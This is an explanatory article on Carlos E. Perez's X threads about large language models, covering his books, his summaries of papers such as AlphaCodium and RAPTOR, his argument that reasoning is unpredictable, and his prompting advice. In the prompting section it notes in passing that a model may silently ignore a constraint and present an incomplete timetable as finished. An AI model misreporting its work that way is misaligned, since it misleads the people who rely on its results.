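# Carlos E. Perez's X threads on the reasoning and capabilities of large language models

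## Who Carlos Perez is, what he posts and who reads it

Carlos E. Perez is a software consultant and author who writes about artificial intelligence on X (formerly Twitter) as @IntuitMachine. He posts long threads, which are series of linked posts, often numbered "1/n", "2/n" and so on. Most are about large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Perez summarizes research papers on LLMs, gives advice on how to instruct them, and argues about whether they reason and how close they are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He also sells books on these subjects.

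### Background and early books

Perez came to AI from the software business. When Jim Rutt interviewed him in 2023 for The Jim Rutt Show's *Carlos Perez on A Pattern Language for Generative AI*, Rutt introduced him as a co-founder of Intuition Machine with more than 20 years in software development and technical consulting. The business directory Motherbase estimates that the company has two to ten people, most likely two. In a notice on the directory, the company offers deep learning to large businesses, describes itself as still in development and looks for partners.

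Perez's first books are about deep learning, the training of neural networks. These are programs with many layers of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had popularized a distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In *Artificial Intuition* (2017), Perez puts deep learning on the fast side, as a machine version of intuition. His company's name and his X handle come from the same idea. One section of the book is titled "Intuition Demolishes Logic", but a later one is about coordinating intuition with rationality, so even then he seems to have wanted some of both.

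His other book of that year, *The Deep Learning AI Playbook*, is for business readers. Perez compares deep learning to the early World Wide Web, which many people struggled for years to make money from, and offers a framework to find profitable uses for deep learning. He calls the book "an opinionated take". It overlaps considerably with *Artificial Intuition*. Sections on natural stupidity, unknowable knowns, AlphaGo Zero (a program that taught itself the game of Go) and AI regulation appear in both tables of contents under the same or nearly the same titles. A library record lists the publisher as CreateSpace, Amazon's former self-publishing service (Perez, 2017). Self-publishing doesn't make the book's ideas wrong, but no publisher's editor or outside reviewer had to approve them.

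On the sales page for *Artificial Intuition*, Perez now presents the book as one of very few that predicted today's generative AI, meaning AI that produces text and images. He says the book covered two of the developments behind generative AI, language models that handle tasks without examples and "reversible diffusion models", a method that image generators later used. He wrote this description after the event, to sell the book. The chapter and section titles name neither development, but the chapters could still discuss them, and early research on diffusion models did exist by 2017. Only the relevant passages in the 2017 text could show whether he predicted what these techniques would become or merely mentioned them.

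### The models he writes about

Developers train a language model on an enormous quantity of writing to predict which word, or piece of a word (a "token"), is likely to come next. They then train it further to follow instructions. The model answers a question one token at a time, adding each token to the text before predicting the next. The text a user supplies is called the prompt, and the amount of text the model can take into account at once is its context window. For the version of GPT-4 that Rutt was using in 2023, the context window was about 8,000 tokens, or some 6,000 words.

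A model's own output becomes part of what it reads, so the steps it writes before an answer can affect that answer. Suppose a model is asked how many books are on a library's shelves if there are 4 shelves of 18 books, 27 books are lent out and 9 come back. If it has to give the number immediately, it must in effect do the whole calculation before its first word. The user can instead put a different problem and its worked solution before the library problem. For example, a baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls and sells 20. 3 times 12 is 36, and 36 minus 20 is 16, so the answer is 16. The model then tends to work through the library problem the same way, writing that 4 times 18 is 72, that 72 minus 27 is 45, and that 45 plus 9 is 54. Because it has already written the 45, it can use that number in the last step.

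These intermediate steps are a chain of thought. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google named the technique in 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. On a set of grade-school word problems, Google's largest model at the time got about 18% right when the examples in the prompt showed only answers, and about 57% when they also showed the steps. Smaller models gained little or nothing. Perez gives a similar explanation on The Jim Rutt Show, saying that a model is more likely to solve a complicated problem if the user tells it to explain the intermediate steps, and that not every model can do it. He adds that the user would send a separate prompt for each step, which is a related technique usually called prompt chaining. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote all its steps in a single reply.

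A large reasoning model (LRM) does this without being asked. Its developers train it to work through intermediate steps before it answers, and OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first that many people used. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (August 2025) describes one system that switches between answering quickly and thinking for longer. *Using GPT-5.4*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, describes a "reasoning effort" setting that lets them control how many tokens the model uses for reasoning before it responds. The older o3 model had low, medium and high settings. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also have "none", which is the default.

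This affects how long prompting advice stays useful. An instruction to work step by step could make a big difference to a 2022 model, but it adds much less to one that already reasons at length. The instruction still has a use, since OpenAI warns in the same guide that prompting is important when the reasoning effort is "none".

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps. To repair a faulty program, it might read the files, change a few lines, run the tests, and try again if any fail. Ordinary software around the model, called the agent harness, gives the model tools, passes the results back to it, and enforces rules such as which files it may access. Two products built on the same model can behave quite differently if their harnesses differ.

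### From books to pattern collections

Since 2023 Perez has written much of his advice as "patterns". The term comes from the architect Christopher Alexander, who wrote down recurring solutions to design problems so that architects could share them and explain their reasons. Programmers adopted the format in the 1990s. Each pattern has a name, a context, the competing considerations that make the problem hard, and examples. Perez was already interested in patterns in 2017, when *Artificial Intuition* included a section on pattern languages.

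GPT-4 generated most of the first collection, *A Pattern Language for Generative AI*, and Perez described the process to Rutt. He asked the model to explain what a pattern language was, which it did correctly, and then asked for prompting patterns ten at a time until it began to repeat itself, at around 70. He added others that he thought GPT-4 was unlikely to know, which brought the total to about 100. He asked the model to group them but found the result pedestrian, so he drew up eight categories of his own, such as "creational", "transformational" and "corrective". An appendix holds patterns from two rival models, Claude and Bard. Much of the remaining work was cutting, pasting and formatting in Word, and he regretted not having written a program to do it.

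One of the simplest patterns is the input-output pair. To get a model to imitate a writer who isn't in its training data, the user gives it a few plain sentences, each followed by that writer's version, and then a new plain sentence to convert. Perez said this sometimes works when an instruction fails. He recalled that GPT-3, given such pairs, produced odd analogies that GPT-4 refused to attempt, but he could not remember an example when Rutt asked for one.

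Perez calls the book "self-generating" because he thinks GPT-4 knew what it could do. He had earlier given it his essay on six levels of AI capability and asked which level it had reached. It picked the one he had in mind, and he took this as a sign that it could examine its own abilities. This is thin evidence, because the essay supplied the scale, and any reader who knew a little about language models could have picked the same level without looking inward. Perez also says that he often doubted an example of a pattern until he tried it and found that it worked. That is better evidence, but it shows that the pattern is useful, not that GPT-4 has self-knowledge, since a model trained on huge amounts of advice about writing and problem-solving could list good techniques with no view of its own workings.

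Perez has since added collections on reasoning models and on agents.

### What he posts

His posts fall into a few kinds that overlap a lot. Rutt first noticed him for his paper summaries, and by 2023 knew the account as a running commentary on machine-learning research. Other posts give prompting advice, often with the results. In the same period, Perez was posting tables in which GPT-4 compared two or more ideas feature by feature. He added one column at a time so that each finished column could guide the next, and labeled rows and columns as in a spreadsheet so that he could ask for more on a single cell.

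Perez also posts about what reasoning is and whether machines do it, and these theoretical posts can turn into debates. In June 2026 he had an exchange with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of companies' claims about language models. Perez also posts in response to new models. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, he asked on Twitter whether anyone had yet written a pattern language for prompting, and that question led to his own book.

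His focus has shifted as the models have changed. In 2017 he wrote about deep learning in general and its possible uses in business. A few years later he was building a Google add-on with GPT-3, a model from 2020. By 2023 his main subject was prompting, and he later turned to reasoning models and agents. The main list of his threads on Thread Reader, a website that turns threads into ordinary pages, ends in March 2025, but he was still arguing about reasoning in his exchange with Marcus more than a year later.

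### Who reads him

In June 2026 the website Digg listed 62,300 followers for the account and ranked it 1,596th among AI accounts. It labeled 124 of them "top followers", including well-known researchers. Yet one exchange that Perez took part in that month drew only about 200 views.

The two figures measure different things. A follower count builds up over years and includes people who have stopped using the site or who never see the posts, because X chooses much of what each user sees. Views are counted for each post, and they can come from people who don't follow the author or several times from the same person. A reply deep in a conversation will usually reach far fewer people than the opening post of a thread, so 200 views for one exchange is a poor estimate of his normal audience. It does show that a post can get few views even from an account with 62,300 followers.

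Influence is harder to count than either. Rutt told Perez that he had learned the table technique from Perez's Twitter feed and now used it all the time. That change in his working habits would appear in the statistics as a few views at most. A thread can also collect many views from people who scroll past it without changing how they work.

The 124 "top followers" are decent evidence that people in the field know of Perez, but they don't show that those people think his summaries are accurate. Researchers may follow an account to hear about new papers, to keep an eye on views they think are wrong, or because they once met the author.

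### His commercial interest

Some of the threads link to Perez's own paid books, so he gains if readers believe that prompting is a deep skill, that mastering it takes a large catalog of techniques, and that each new type of model needs a new catalog. He may well believe all of this himself, and some of it may be true. But when he presents a paper as proof that a prompting method matters and then links to a book that teaches it, readers have reason to check how large the effect was and in which models the researchers found it.

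Anyone can see the link, so Perez's commercial interest is not hidden, and it is hardly unique to him. OpenAI also had a product to sell when it introduced GPT-5 as its "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet". The interest also has little bearing on much of what he posts. His summary of a paper is right or wrong regardless of what he sells, and anyone who has the paper can check it.

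## How the threads summarize research papers, and how accurately

Perez's paper threads from early 2024 usually follow the same form. He opens with a problem with language models, sets out the researchers' method as a numbered list, gives the gain they claim, adds his own judgment, and links to the paper. This form works well for a paper that introduces a method and reports a score, but it leaves no obvious place for how the researchers measured the gain or where the method failed. Because his judgment comes straight after the claimed gain, readers can easily mistake it for part of the result.

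Nobody seems to have published a criticism of these summaries that names Perez. But the papers are public, so readers can check the threads' strong phrases, such as "entirely novel" and "invaluable for dynamic real-world deployments", against what the researchers tested.

### AlphaCodium

*Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman, 2024) describes a way to get better programs from an existing model without retraining it. The paper uses problems from programming competitions. Each problem has a long description and a few public tests, which pair an input with the correct output. A program counts as correct only if it also passes about 200 hidden tests.

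The model first restates the problem in bullet points and explains the expected output of each public test. It sketches two or three solutions, ranks them, and creates six to eight more tests before writing a program. Ordinary software runs the program on the tests and returns any error messages, and the model tries to fix what failed.

Some of the invented tests will be wrong, and if a correct program fails one of them, the model may "fix" the program and break it. Ridnik and colleagues therefore keep every test the program has passed as a "test anchor", starting with the public tests, which they know are right. After any later fix, the program must still pass all the anchors. Perez's line on test anchors is garbled, so a reader who wanted to build the system would need the paper for this step.

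GPT-4 solved 19% of the 107 validation problems within five submitted programs when given one direct prompt, and 44% with AlphaCodium. On the 165 test problems, its score rose from 12% to 29%. Two other models improved by 9 to 13 points. These are large gains, but AlphaCodium calls the model 15 to 20 times for each program, or about 100 times for five, while a direct prompt presumably needs one call for each. Ridnik and colleagues did not test GPT-4 with 100 direct attempts and the public tests to choose among them. They also report scores only for the whole procedure, so the paper doesn't show how much the test anchors or the bullet points contribute.

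"Entirely novel" overstates AlphaCodium's originality. Ridnik and colleagues call it "a new approach", but they also discuss the earlier systems CodeChain, in which a model repeatedly revises its own code, and DeepMind's AlphaCode, which generates up to a million programs and filters them. With GPT-3.5, AlphaCodium scored 17% on the test, above CodeChain's reported 14%. AlphaCodium looks like a good new combination of ideas, several of which other researchers already had.

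### RAPTOR

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation to let a language model look things up. They split documents into short chunks, find the chunks most similar to the user's question, and put them in the prompt. This works badly when no single chunk holds the answer. In *RAPTOR*, Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking how Cinderella reached her happy ending, where the answer depends on the whole story.

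RAPTOR's solution is a tree of summaries. The software splits a text into chunks of about 100 tokens, groups chunks on similar subjects even if they are far apart in the text, and has GPT-3.5 summarize each group. It then keeps grouping and summarizing the summaries until no further grouping is feasible. For each question, the software searches the original chunks and all the summaries together, so it can supply a detail, a broad summary or both.

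Most of the measured gains are modest. On QuALITY (multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens), the tree raised accuracy by about two points, although the abstract highlights a 20-point improvement. On QASPER (questions about research papers), it added about half a point with one small model and somewhat more with GPT-4.

| Questions | Comparison | Before | With RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
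| QuALITY | Same retriever and small model, tree added | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| QuALITY | GPT-3, ordinary retrieval against RAPTOR | 60.4 | 62.4 |
| QASPER | Same retriever and small model, tree added | 36.2 | 36.7 |
| QASPER | GPT-4, ordinary retrieval against RAPTOR | 53.0 | 55.7 |
| QuALITY | Previous record against RAPTOR with GPT-4 | 62.3 | 82.6 |

The system that set the record in the last row used both the tree and a different, much stronger model than the earlier system did. The main results don't include GPT-4 with ordinary retrieval on QuALITY, so they don't show how much of the 20 points came from the tree. The tree probably accounts for a small part, because GPT-3 with RAPTOR only roughly matched the old record.

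Sarthi and colleagues also tested whether the upper layers of the tree matter. For one story, searching only the original chunks gave 57.9% accuracy, and searching the whole tree gave 73.7%. These percentages are consistent with 19 questions, which would make the difference three correct answers.

Perez's phrase "invaluable for dynamic real-world deployments" has no support in RAPTOR's main experiments, which all use fixed collections of books, film scripts, papers and passages. Sarthi and colleagues write in the abstract that retrieval helps models adapt to a changing world, but that is a reason to use retrieval in general. A tree of summaries could even be harder to keep current, since a new document may change several summaries above it. Perez did pick a paper that lasted, though, as *DTCRS* (2026) still used RAPTOR as a comparison for a newer tree method more than two years later.

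### The multi-agent survey and MechGPT

A survey fits Perez's usual form less well, because it reports no gain of its own. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing multi-agent systems by the environment the agents act in, how designers give them roles, how they communicate, and how they improve from feedback.

Guo and colleagues describe four communication structures. Agents can work in layers, talk directly to one another, go through a central agent, or post messages to a shared pool from which each takes what it needs. Perez's thread lists only three, but he linked to a copy on the paper-sharing site ResearchGate and may have read a different version. The omission is small. The survey's warnings matter more to anyone who wants to build such a system: one agent's false statement can spread to the others, each added agent uses more computing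 power, and many applications lack good tests.

Perez's thread on MechGPT, a language model with extra training in the mechanics of materials, included the unflattering finding that retrieval doesn't significantly improve answers the model can already give. The visible posts don't name the paper, but their content matches Buehler's *Generative retrieval-augmented ontologic graph and multi-agent strategies* (2023). Buehler drew this conclusion after asking MechGPT questions in its field with and without retrieval and finding the answers similar.

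Retrieval did help with molybdenene, a material made too recently to be in the training data. MechGPT's first answer was that nobody had made it yet. Given the relevant paper, it correctly described the material's square lattice. Buehler judged example answers rather than scoring a large set, so both findings are tentative. Still, a writer who only wanted to promote retrieval would have had good reason to omit the first.

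### Ruis and colleagues: what the study did

In late 2024 Perez posted about *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), a study of where models' reasoning comes from. A model that works out (7 − 4) × 7 might be recalling "7 − 4 = 3" and "3 × 7 = 21" from its training data, or it might have learned a procedure that works for other numbers too. The researchers tried to tell which by finding the training documents that affected the answers.

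The direct way would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Doing that for millions of documents is impossible in practice, so they used influence functions, which estimate the result without retraining. The method imagines giving one document slightly more weight in training, works out how the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would shift, and then works out how that shift would affect the answer:

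$$I_f(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^T H^{-1} \nabla L(x,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L(x,\theta)$ for its error in predicting document $x$, and $f$ for the log-probability it gives to the answer. The two gradients, marked $\nabla$, show how the error and the log-probability change with the parameters. $H$ describes how sharply the total training error curves around the current parameters, so when $H$ is large, one document can't change them much.

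Suppose a model has a single parameter, and raising it reduces the error on a document at a rate of 2 and raises the answer's log-probability at a rate of 3. If $H$ is 4, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2), or 1.5. It is positive because training on the document raises the parameter, which makes the answer more likely.

A real model has billions of parameters, which makes $H$ too large to calculate. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent and covers only some of the parameters. They divided each score by the information in the answer, to make answers of different lengths comparable, and ranked the documents. As a check, they removed highly ranked documents from a smaller training stage and retrained. Accuracy fell more than when they removed random documents.

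The researchers studied the 7-billion- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R model. They ranked 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points, and simple linear equations. The models could do each task at least 80% of the time.

### What they found

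Documents that helped with one reasoning question often helped with others of the same type. The correlation between the documents' scores was 0.89 for one pair of questions that differed only in their numbers. It averaged 0.06 between factual questions for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger. Some of the effect comes from formatting, since the correlation was 0.55 for a pair with the same task but different formatting. The correlation between linear equation questions averaged only 0.16, and documents did not generally help across different types of task.

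The team also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers to the questions. According to a blog post by Ruis and colleagues, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions that the smaller model got right and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, they found the answers only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, but they often found a method. Documents showing how to calculate a slope ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and all 20 of the larger model's.

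Code was heavily overrepresented among the influential documents, but this is hard to interpret because it was overrepresented both among documents that made answers more likely and among those that made them less likely. The blog post also reports a somewhat similar mix of sources for control questions that needed no reasoning.

The main limitation is that 2.5 billion tokens are a small sample of the training data, so the models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to reasoning steps and these were not influential. Their argument is decent for arithmetic, where they found such steps for 13 of 20 questions, but weaker for slopes and equations, where they found three steps in total. They also left out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and tested only mathematical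 reasoning. They describe their results as evidence rather than proof.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports a more direct test of a related idea. Training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, code or mathematics improved the later training in several areas. The abstract data were quite different from the web documents that Ruis and colleagues ranked, so the result supports the general idea more than their specific findings.

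### From the paper to Benzinga

This account of Perez's thread on the study comes from a Benzinga story, *Are ChatGPT Like LLMS 'Digital Gods' Or Just 'Imitating Monkeys'*. According to Benzinga, Perez questioned what LLMs can do, noting that they handle complex problems but often stumble on simple logical steps, and then pointed to the study. Pierre Ferragu, an analyst at New Street Research, shared the post and joked that half his brain saw LLMs as "digital gods" and the other half as "glorified digital imitating monkeys". He thought the truth was probably in between. Benzinga based its headline on the joke, which doesn't describe the experiments.

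Benzinga kept the contrast between facts and reasoning, and even named EK-FAC. But it generalized findings from two models on three easy mathematical tasks to "LLMs", which it said "consistently" relied on procedures. It also moved the role of code to the front and left out the limitations. The remark about simple logical steps matches the paper's abstract, where Ruis and colleagues mention surprising gaps in reasoning, but they did not design their experiments to explain those gaps.

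The story also gave the study a more doubtful tone than its results justify. The first author had expected to find models retrieving answers and was surprised to find something more general, which is mildly good news about LLMs. If Benzinga described the thread fairly, Perez used an encouraging paper to raise doubts. That is evidence against the charge that he simply hypes whatever he reads, although "entirely novel" and "invaluable" are still overstatements.

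It isn't clear who made each change. Benzinga says it produced the article partly with an AI tool, Benzinga Neuro, so the shift from two models to all LLMs could have come from Perez, an editor or the software.

Perez uses such tools too. He has said he used NotebookLM, a Google program that answers questions about sources a user supplies, to extract points from a video by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. That doesn't show that he used AI for the paper threads. Numbered lists don't show it either, since people wrote them long before chatbots did. The garbled line about test anchors, which he posted under his name, could be a program's mistake or his own.

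## Perez's account of reasoning and his advice on prompting

Perez's theoretical threads are harder to check than his paper summaries because there is no original to compare them with, but readers can test the arguments in them. Much of his thinking follows from his 2020 claim that people act first and reason only when they must.

### Intuition first

An experienced driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes before thinking about the child who may follow it. If a passenger asks why, the driver can give a good reason, but only thought of it after braking. People reason deliberately when habit isn't enough, for example when their usual road is closed.

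If most human thinking is like the braking, a machine that learns quick judgments from examples reproduces most of it. Neural networks learn this way, without explicit rules for recognizing a ball, which is why Perez calls them intuition machines.

He had compared the two well before 2020. In *Deep Learning, Artificial Intuition and the Quest for AGI* (2017), an essay that the website KDnuggets republished, he wrote that older AI methods had concentrated on logic, and that humanity had "luckily stumbled upon Artificial Intuition" in deep learning. He drew on the researcher Monica Anderson, who thought building an intelligent system from intelligent parts only pushes the problem down a level. She wanted simple parts, such as trial and error or remembering failures. Perez largely agreed and preferred systems in which each part acts only on local information. He admitted that deep learning doesn't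 quite fit, since the usual training method sends information about the whole network's error back to every part.

Kahneman made a similar comparison that January. Fortune (2017) reported that he called Go "a game of intuition" and thought AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a champion, seemed to mimic fast thinking. But AlphaGo was only partly an intuition machine. The computer scientist Fabrizio Falchi explains that its neural networks estimated which moves looked promising and who was likely to win, and a separate search procedure then chose the move.

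The 2020 claim is reasonable as a description of everyday life. An essay from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health discusses a related view, from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, that reasoning evolved to help people share and test their intuitions. However, a lot can depend on reasoning even if people rarely do it. An engineer might reason carefully for one hour a week, and that hour might decide whether a bridge stands up. Neural networks and human intuition are both fast and hard to explain, but this does not show that they work the same way.

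### The argument that reasoning is unpredictable

By late 2024 some of these intuition machines were writing out long chains of thought. In a December thread, Perez argued that nobody could predict where this would lead. His argument has four steps:

1. Reasoning goes beyond matching patterns in past data.
2. Reasoning is computationally irreducible, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for a process whose outcome can be found only by running every step.
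3. The possible future states of a reasoning system can't be listed in advance. The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls this property unprestateability.
4. Therefore, nobody can foresee the results of reasoning.

Perez called the argument "air-tight". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had reached the same conclusion in a talk two days before Perez's first thread on the subject. Dastin (2024), in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, quotes him: "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes". Dastin's example is a move by AlphaGo that baffled experts, and Sutskever's is chess programs whose play the best human players can't predict. In the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, Sutskever adds that deep learning had been predictable so far because it copied human intuition. Perez's version offers more to test because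 it has more theory behind it.

The claim that reasoning goes beyond pattern matching has some support. Ruis and colleagues found that models drew on general procedures for easy mathematics rather than stored answers. But a procedure is itself a kind of pattern, and using one doesn't make the result unpredictable. Better reasoning can even make a model easier to predict. If a model divides two long numbers that nobody has divided before, it can't be recalling the answer, but anyone with a calculator can work out what it will write if it divides correctly.

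### Whether models are irreducible

Wolfram's favorite example of an apparently irreducible process is Rule 30. It starts with a row of white cells that has one black cell in the middle, and it produces each new row from the one above. If the cell directly above a new cell and that cell's right-hand neighbor are both white, the new cell has the same color as the left-hand neighbor of the cell above. Otherwise it has the opposite color from that left-hand neighbor.

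The middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, black, black. It continues without any obvious pattern, and the straightforward way to find the thousandth cell is to compute all the rows before it.

There might still be a shortcut. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for solutions to three problems he had wondered about for more than 35 years. One of them, Silicon UK reported, asks whether finding the nth cell always takes work at least proportional to n. Wolfram was still looking for a proof that Rule 30, his favorite rule, has no such shortcut, even though the rule can be stated in a few sentences.

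Perez assumes, without proof, that language models' reasoning is irreducible, but there is some evidence that much of it can be shortened. Microsoft Research found pairs of reasoning models with similar accuracy on the same task, one of which used far more tokens than the other, so the longer chains of thought evidently weren't necessary for that accuracy. This doesn't refute irreducibility in the strict sense, because predicting a model's exact wording might still require running the model. But most users care more about the answer than the exact wording.

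Even if Perez is right about irreducibility, it would only rule out a shortcut to an exact output. It wouldn't rule out statistical forecasts. Suppose a model has solved 80% of a large set of algebra problems, and someone gives it 100 new ones of the same kind. Nobody may be able to say which ones it will get wrong. But if its errors are independent, the expected score is 80, with a standard deviation of

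$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 4$$

About 95% of such tests would give a score between 72% and 88%. With 10,000 problems, the range would be about 79% to 81%. The same kind of forecast is possible for Rule 30. Over long runs, about half of the middle cells are black, although whether the two colors occur equally often in the long run is another of Wolfram's prize questions.

Researchers often use such regularities. Microsoft Research averaged models' accuracy over five runs and found that on one route-planning problem the advantage of reasoning models shrank as the number of stops rose from 6 to 13. A company could use a trend like that to decide which jobs to give a model, without knowing what the model will write.

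These forecasts depend on the new problems resembling the old ones, and an agent working on unfamiliar software may meet problems that no test covered. An average is also a poor guide to rare disasters. If a model does something harmful once in 50,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will probably miss it. These weaknesses support the claim that nobody can rule out surprises from a single run, but Perez claimed more than that.

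### Listing the possibilities

Kauffman's idea is separate from irreducibility. In Rule 30, for example, each cell is either black or white, so it is easy to list every possible row, even if the only way to find the actual row is to run the rule. A process can therefore be irreducible even when its possible states can be listed, so Perez has to support the two claims separately.

For text, the claim is literally false. A model that chooses from 100,000 tokens and stops after 1,000 has at most $10^{5000}$ possible full-length answers, which is a huge but finite number. Kauffman's idea fits better with what people do with the answers, since nobody can list every future use of a new program or proof.

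People can still foresee a lot without a complete list. Nobody could list everything a toddler might do in a kitchen, but any parent can foresee trouble with the stove. Similarly, in Sutskever's chess example, a spectator may have no idea what a strong program's next move will be but can still safely bet that it will beat an amateur.

So the argument isn't conclusive. It is most convincing about the exact words of a long, difficult answer. It is weak for problems whose answers people can work out some other way, and it doesn't apply to success rates.

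### Two meanings of "emergent"

Perez calls the new results of an open-ended process "emergent". He used the word similarly in his 2017 KDnuggets essay, where he wrote that simple parts following local rules can produce complex behavior. His example was Conway's Game of Life, in which cells follow fixed rules, as in Rule 30, but on a two-dimensional grid.

Researchers who study language models usually mean something narrower by "emergent". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it from the small models' scores. The next year Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the sudden jumps in ability often come from the way researchers score the answers.

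Suppose a model has to write a five-digit number, and only a perfect answer counts. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will get the whole number right about 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it will succeed 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77%. The model's accuracy on each digit may have improved steadily, but a graph of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

In *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, De Wynter (2024) reviewed over 2,000 papers from 2020 to 2024 and sided with Schaeffer and colleagues. Of the papers that claimed both record results and emergent abilities, only a quarter included statistical tests or a breakdown of errors. Claims of emergence became less common between 2023 and 2024, while claims that models can reason became more common. GPT-4o labeled the papers, with about 92% accuracy in spot checks, so the broad trends are more reliable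 than the exact figures.

The review, which cites work from as late as 2025, still calls the usual definition of emergence slightly vague because the definition doesn't specify which problems count as more complex. Wei and colleagues were concerned with model size, but a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026 can also do better by spending longer on a problem, so a sudden improvement is weaker evidence about the effect of size than it was in 2022.

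None of this settles whether Perez is right, because a model could improve smoothly with size and still write a proof nobody expected, and a sudden jump on a graph wouldn't show that a model's reasoning is open-ended.

### The prompting advice

In early 2025 Perez recommended giving step-by-step instructions to ordinary chat models and stating the goal for reasoning models. He compared the two to the programming languages Python and SQL. To find overdue library books in Python, a programmer typically writes instructions to go through the loans one by one, check each date, and add the late ones to a list. In SQL, the programmer describes the result, as in `SELECT title FROM loans WHERE days_late > 30`, and the database determines how to retrieve it.

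Suppose a school wants a timetable for its parents' evening. A prompt for an ordinary model might be:

> Here are the families' requests and the teachers' free times. First, find the families who can come at only one time and book them in. Next, place the families with several children, keeping their appointments close together. Then fit in everyone else. Finally, check that no teacher has two families at once, and show the timetable as a table.

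For a reasoning model, the school could write:

> Make a timetable for parents' evening from the requests and free times below. Every family must see each of its children's teachers once. No teacher can see two families at the same time, and nobody should wait more than 20 minutes between appointments. If no timetable meets all these rules, tell me which requests clash. Show the result as a table.

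The step-by-step prompt commits the model to one method, which may lead to a dead end. The goal prompt leaves the method open but defines success more strictly. It has to, because the SQL analogy fails here. A database that accepts a query returns exactly the rows that match it, but a language model may ignore the waiting limit without saying so and present its timetable as finished, so someone still has to check the result.

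Other people had already given much the same advice. In September 2024, soon after o1 came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the prompting expert Riley Goodside's version, "Just say what you want and pray". According to Scale AI's summary, OpenAI recommended giving o1 simple, direct instructions and not asking it for a chain of thought. Microsoft told its customers that o1 and o3-mini work through the steps without being prompted to. In February 2025 Willison discussed OpenAI's newer tips in *OpenAI reasoning models*, including making the goal as unambiguous as possible. Perez's SQL comparison is a helpful way to remember the advice.

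He also recommended composite prompts, which combine several components. Developers and users gave mixed guidance on how much to include in a prompt. *o1 isn't a chat model (and that's the point)*, an essay from early 2025, recommends writing a brief instead of a prompt and giving ten times as much context as seems necessary. But according to Scale AI, OpenAI warned that irrelevant context can distract o1 more than it distracted earlier GPT models. These recommendations are compatible if everything in the brief is relevant. The school should include the teachers' free times, even if they run to several pages, and leave out the minutes of the meeting that chose the date.

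Perez's most elaborate suggestion is to use a chat model, then Deep Research (an OpenAI tool that searches the web over many steps), then a reasoning model, in a loop. A school that needs a new boiler might use the chat model to turn its rough notes into a clear question, Deep Research to collect prices and grant rules, and the reasoning model to compare the options. It would then take any gaps in the comparison back to the chat model as the next question.

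The stages are less distinct than they look, because Deep Research itself runs on an early version of o3, a reasoning model, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). The loop is probably useful in practice because it lets the user check the material between stages. If Deep Research finds an out-of-date price and nobody notices, the reasoning model may recommend the wrong boiler even if its comparison is otherwise sound.

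By 2026 Perez's division between kinds of models was harder to apply, because one model could be either kind. With the reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-5.4 behaves more like an ordinary chat model. Which advice applies therefore depends on the setting as well as the model. Clear goals and a way to recognize success seem useful in either case.

Much of the step-by-step instruction has also moved out of the prompts that users type. According to *Harness Resilience* (2026), productivity in AI-assisted programming increasingly depends on the agent harness, which includes standing prompts. In June 2026, Perez and Gary Marcus disagreed about what the success of harnesses meant.

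### The exchange with Gary Marcus

Marcus said that developers build agent harnesses from the symbolic methods he had long advocated. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and symbols, such as "if the test fails, run the repair step", and a neurosymbolic system combines such rules with neural networks. Perez replied that language and institutions already impose order on human intuition.

Marcus makes his case at greater length in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, an essay about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code had leaked. He points to a 3,167-line section of the program with 486 branch points, much of it a huge set of IF-THEN rules inside a fixed loop. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

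The leaked code shows that a leading AI product relies on a lot of conventional software. This is evidence against the view that a neural network alone is enough, as AlphaGo's search procedure was years earlier. But nearly every large program contains thousands of IF-THEN rules, many of them for routine tasks such as handling error messages, so the number of rules doesn't show how much they contribute. Measuring that would require running the same model in a simple harness and an elaborate one, running a weaker model in the elaborate harness, and comparing the results.

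Harnesses also contain plenty of ordinary language. *Agent Harness Engineering*, by the software engineer Addy Osmani, lists system prompts, skill files and other written instructions among their components. A neural network has to interpret these instructions, so they differ from classical symbolic AI and are close to what Perez had in mind.

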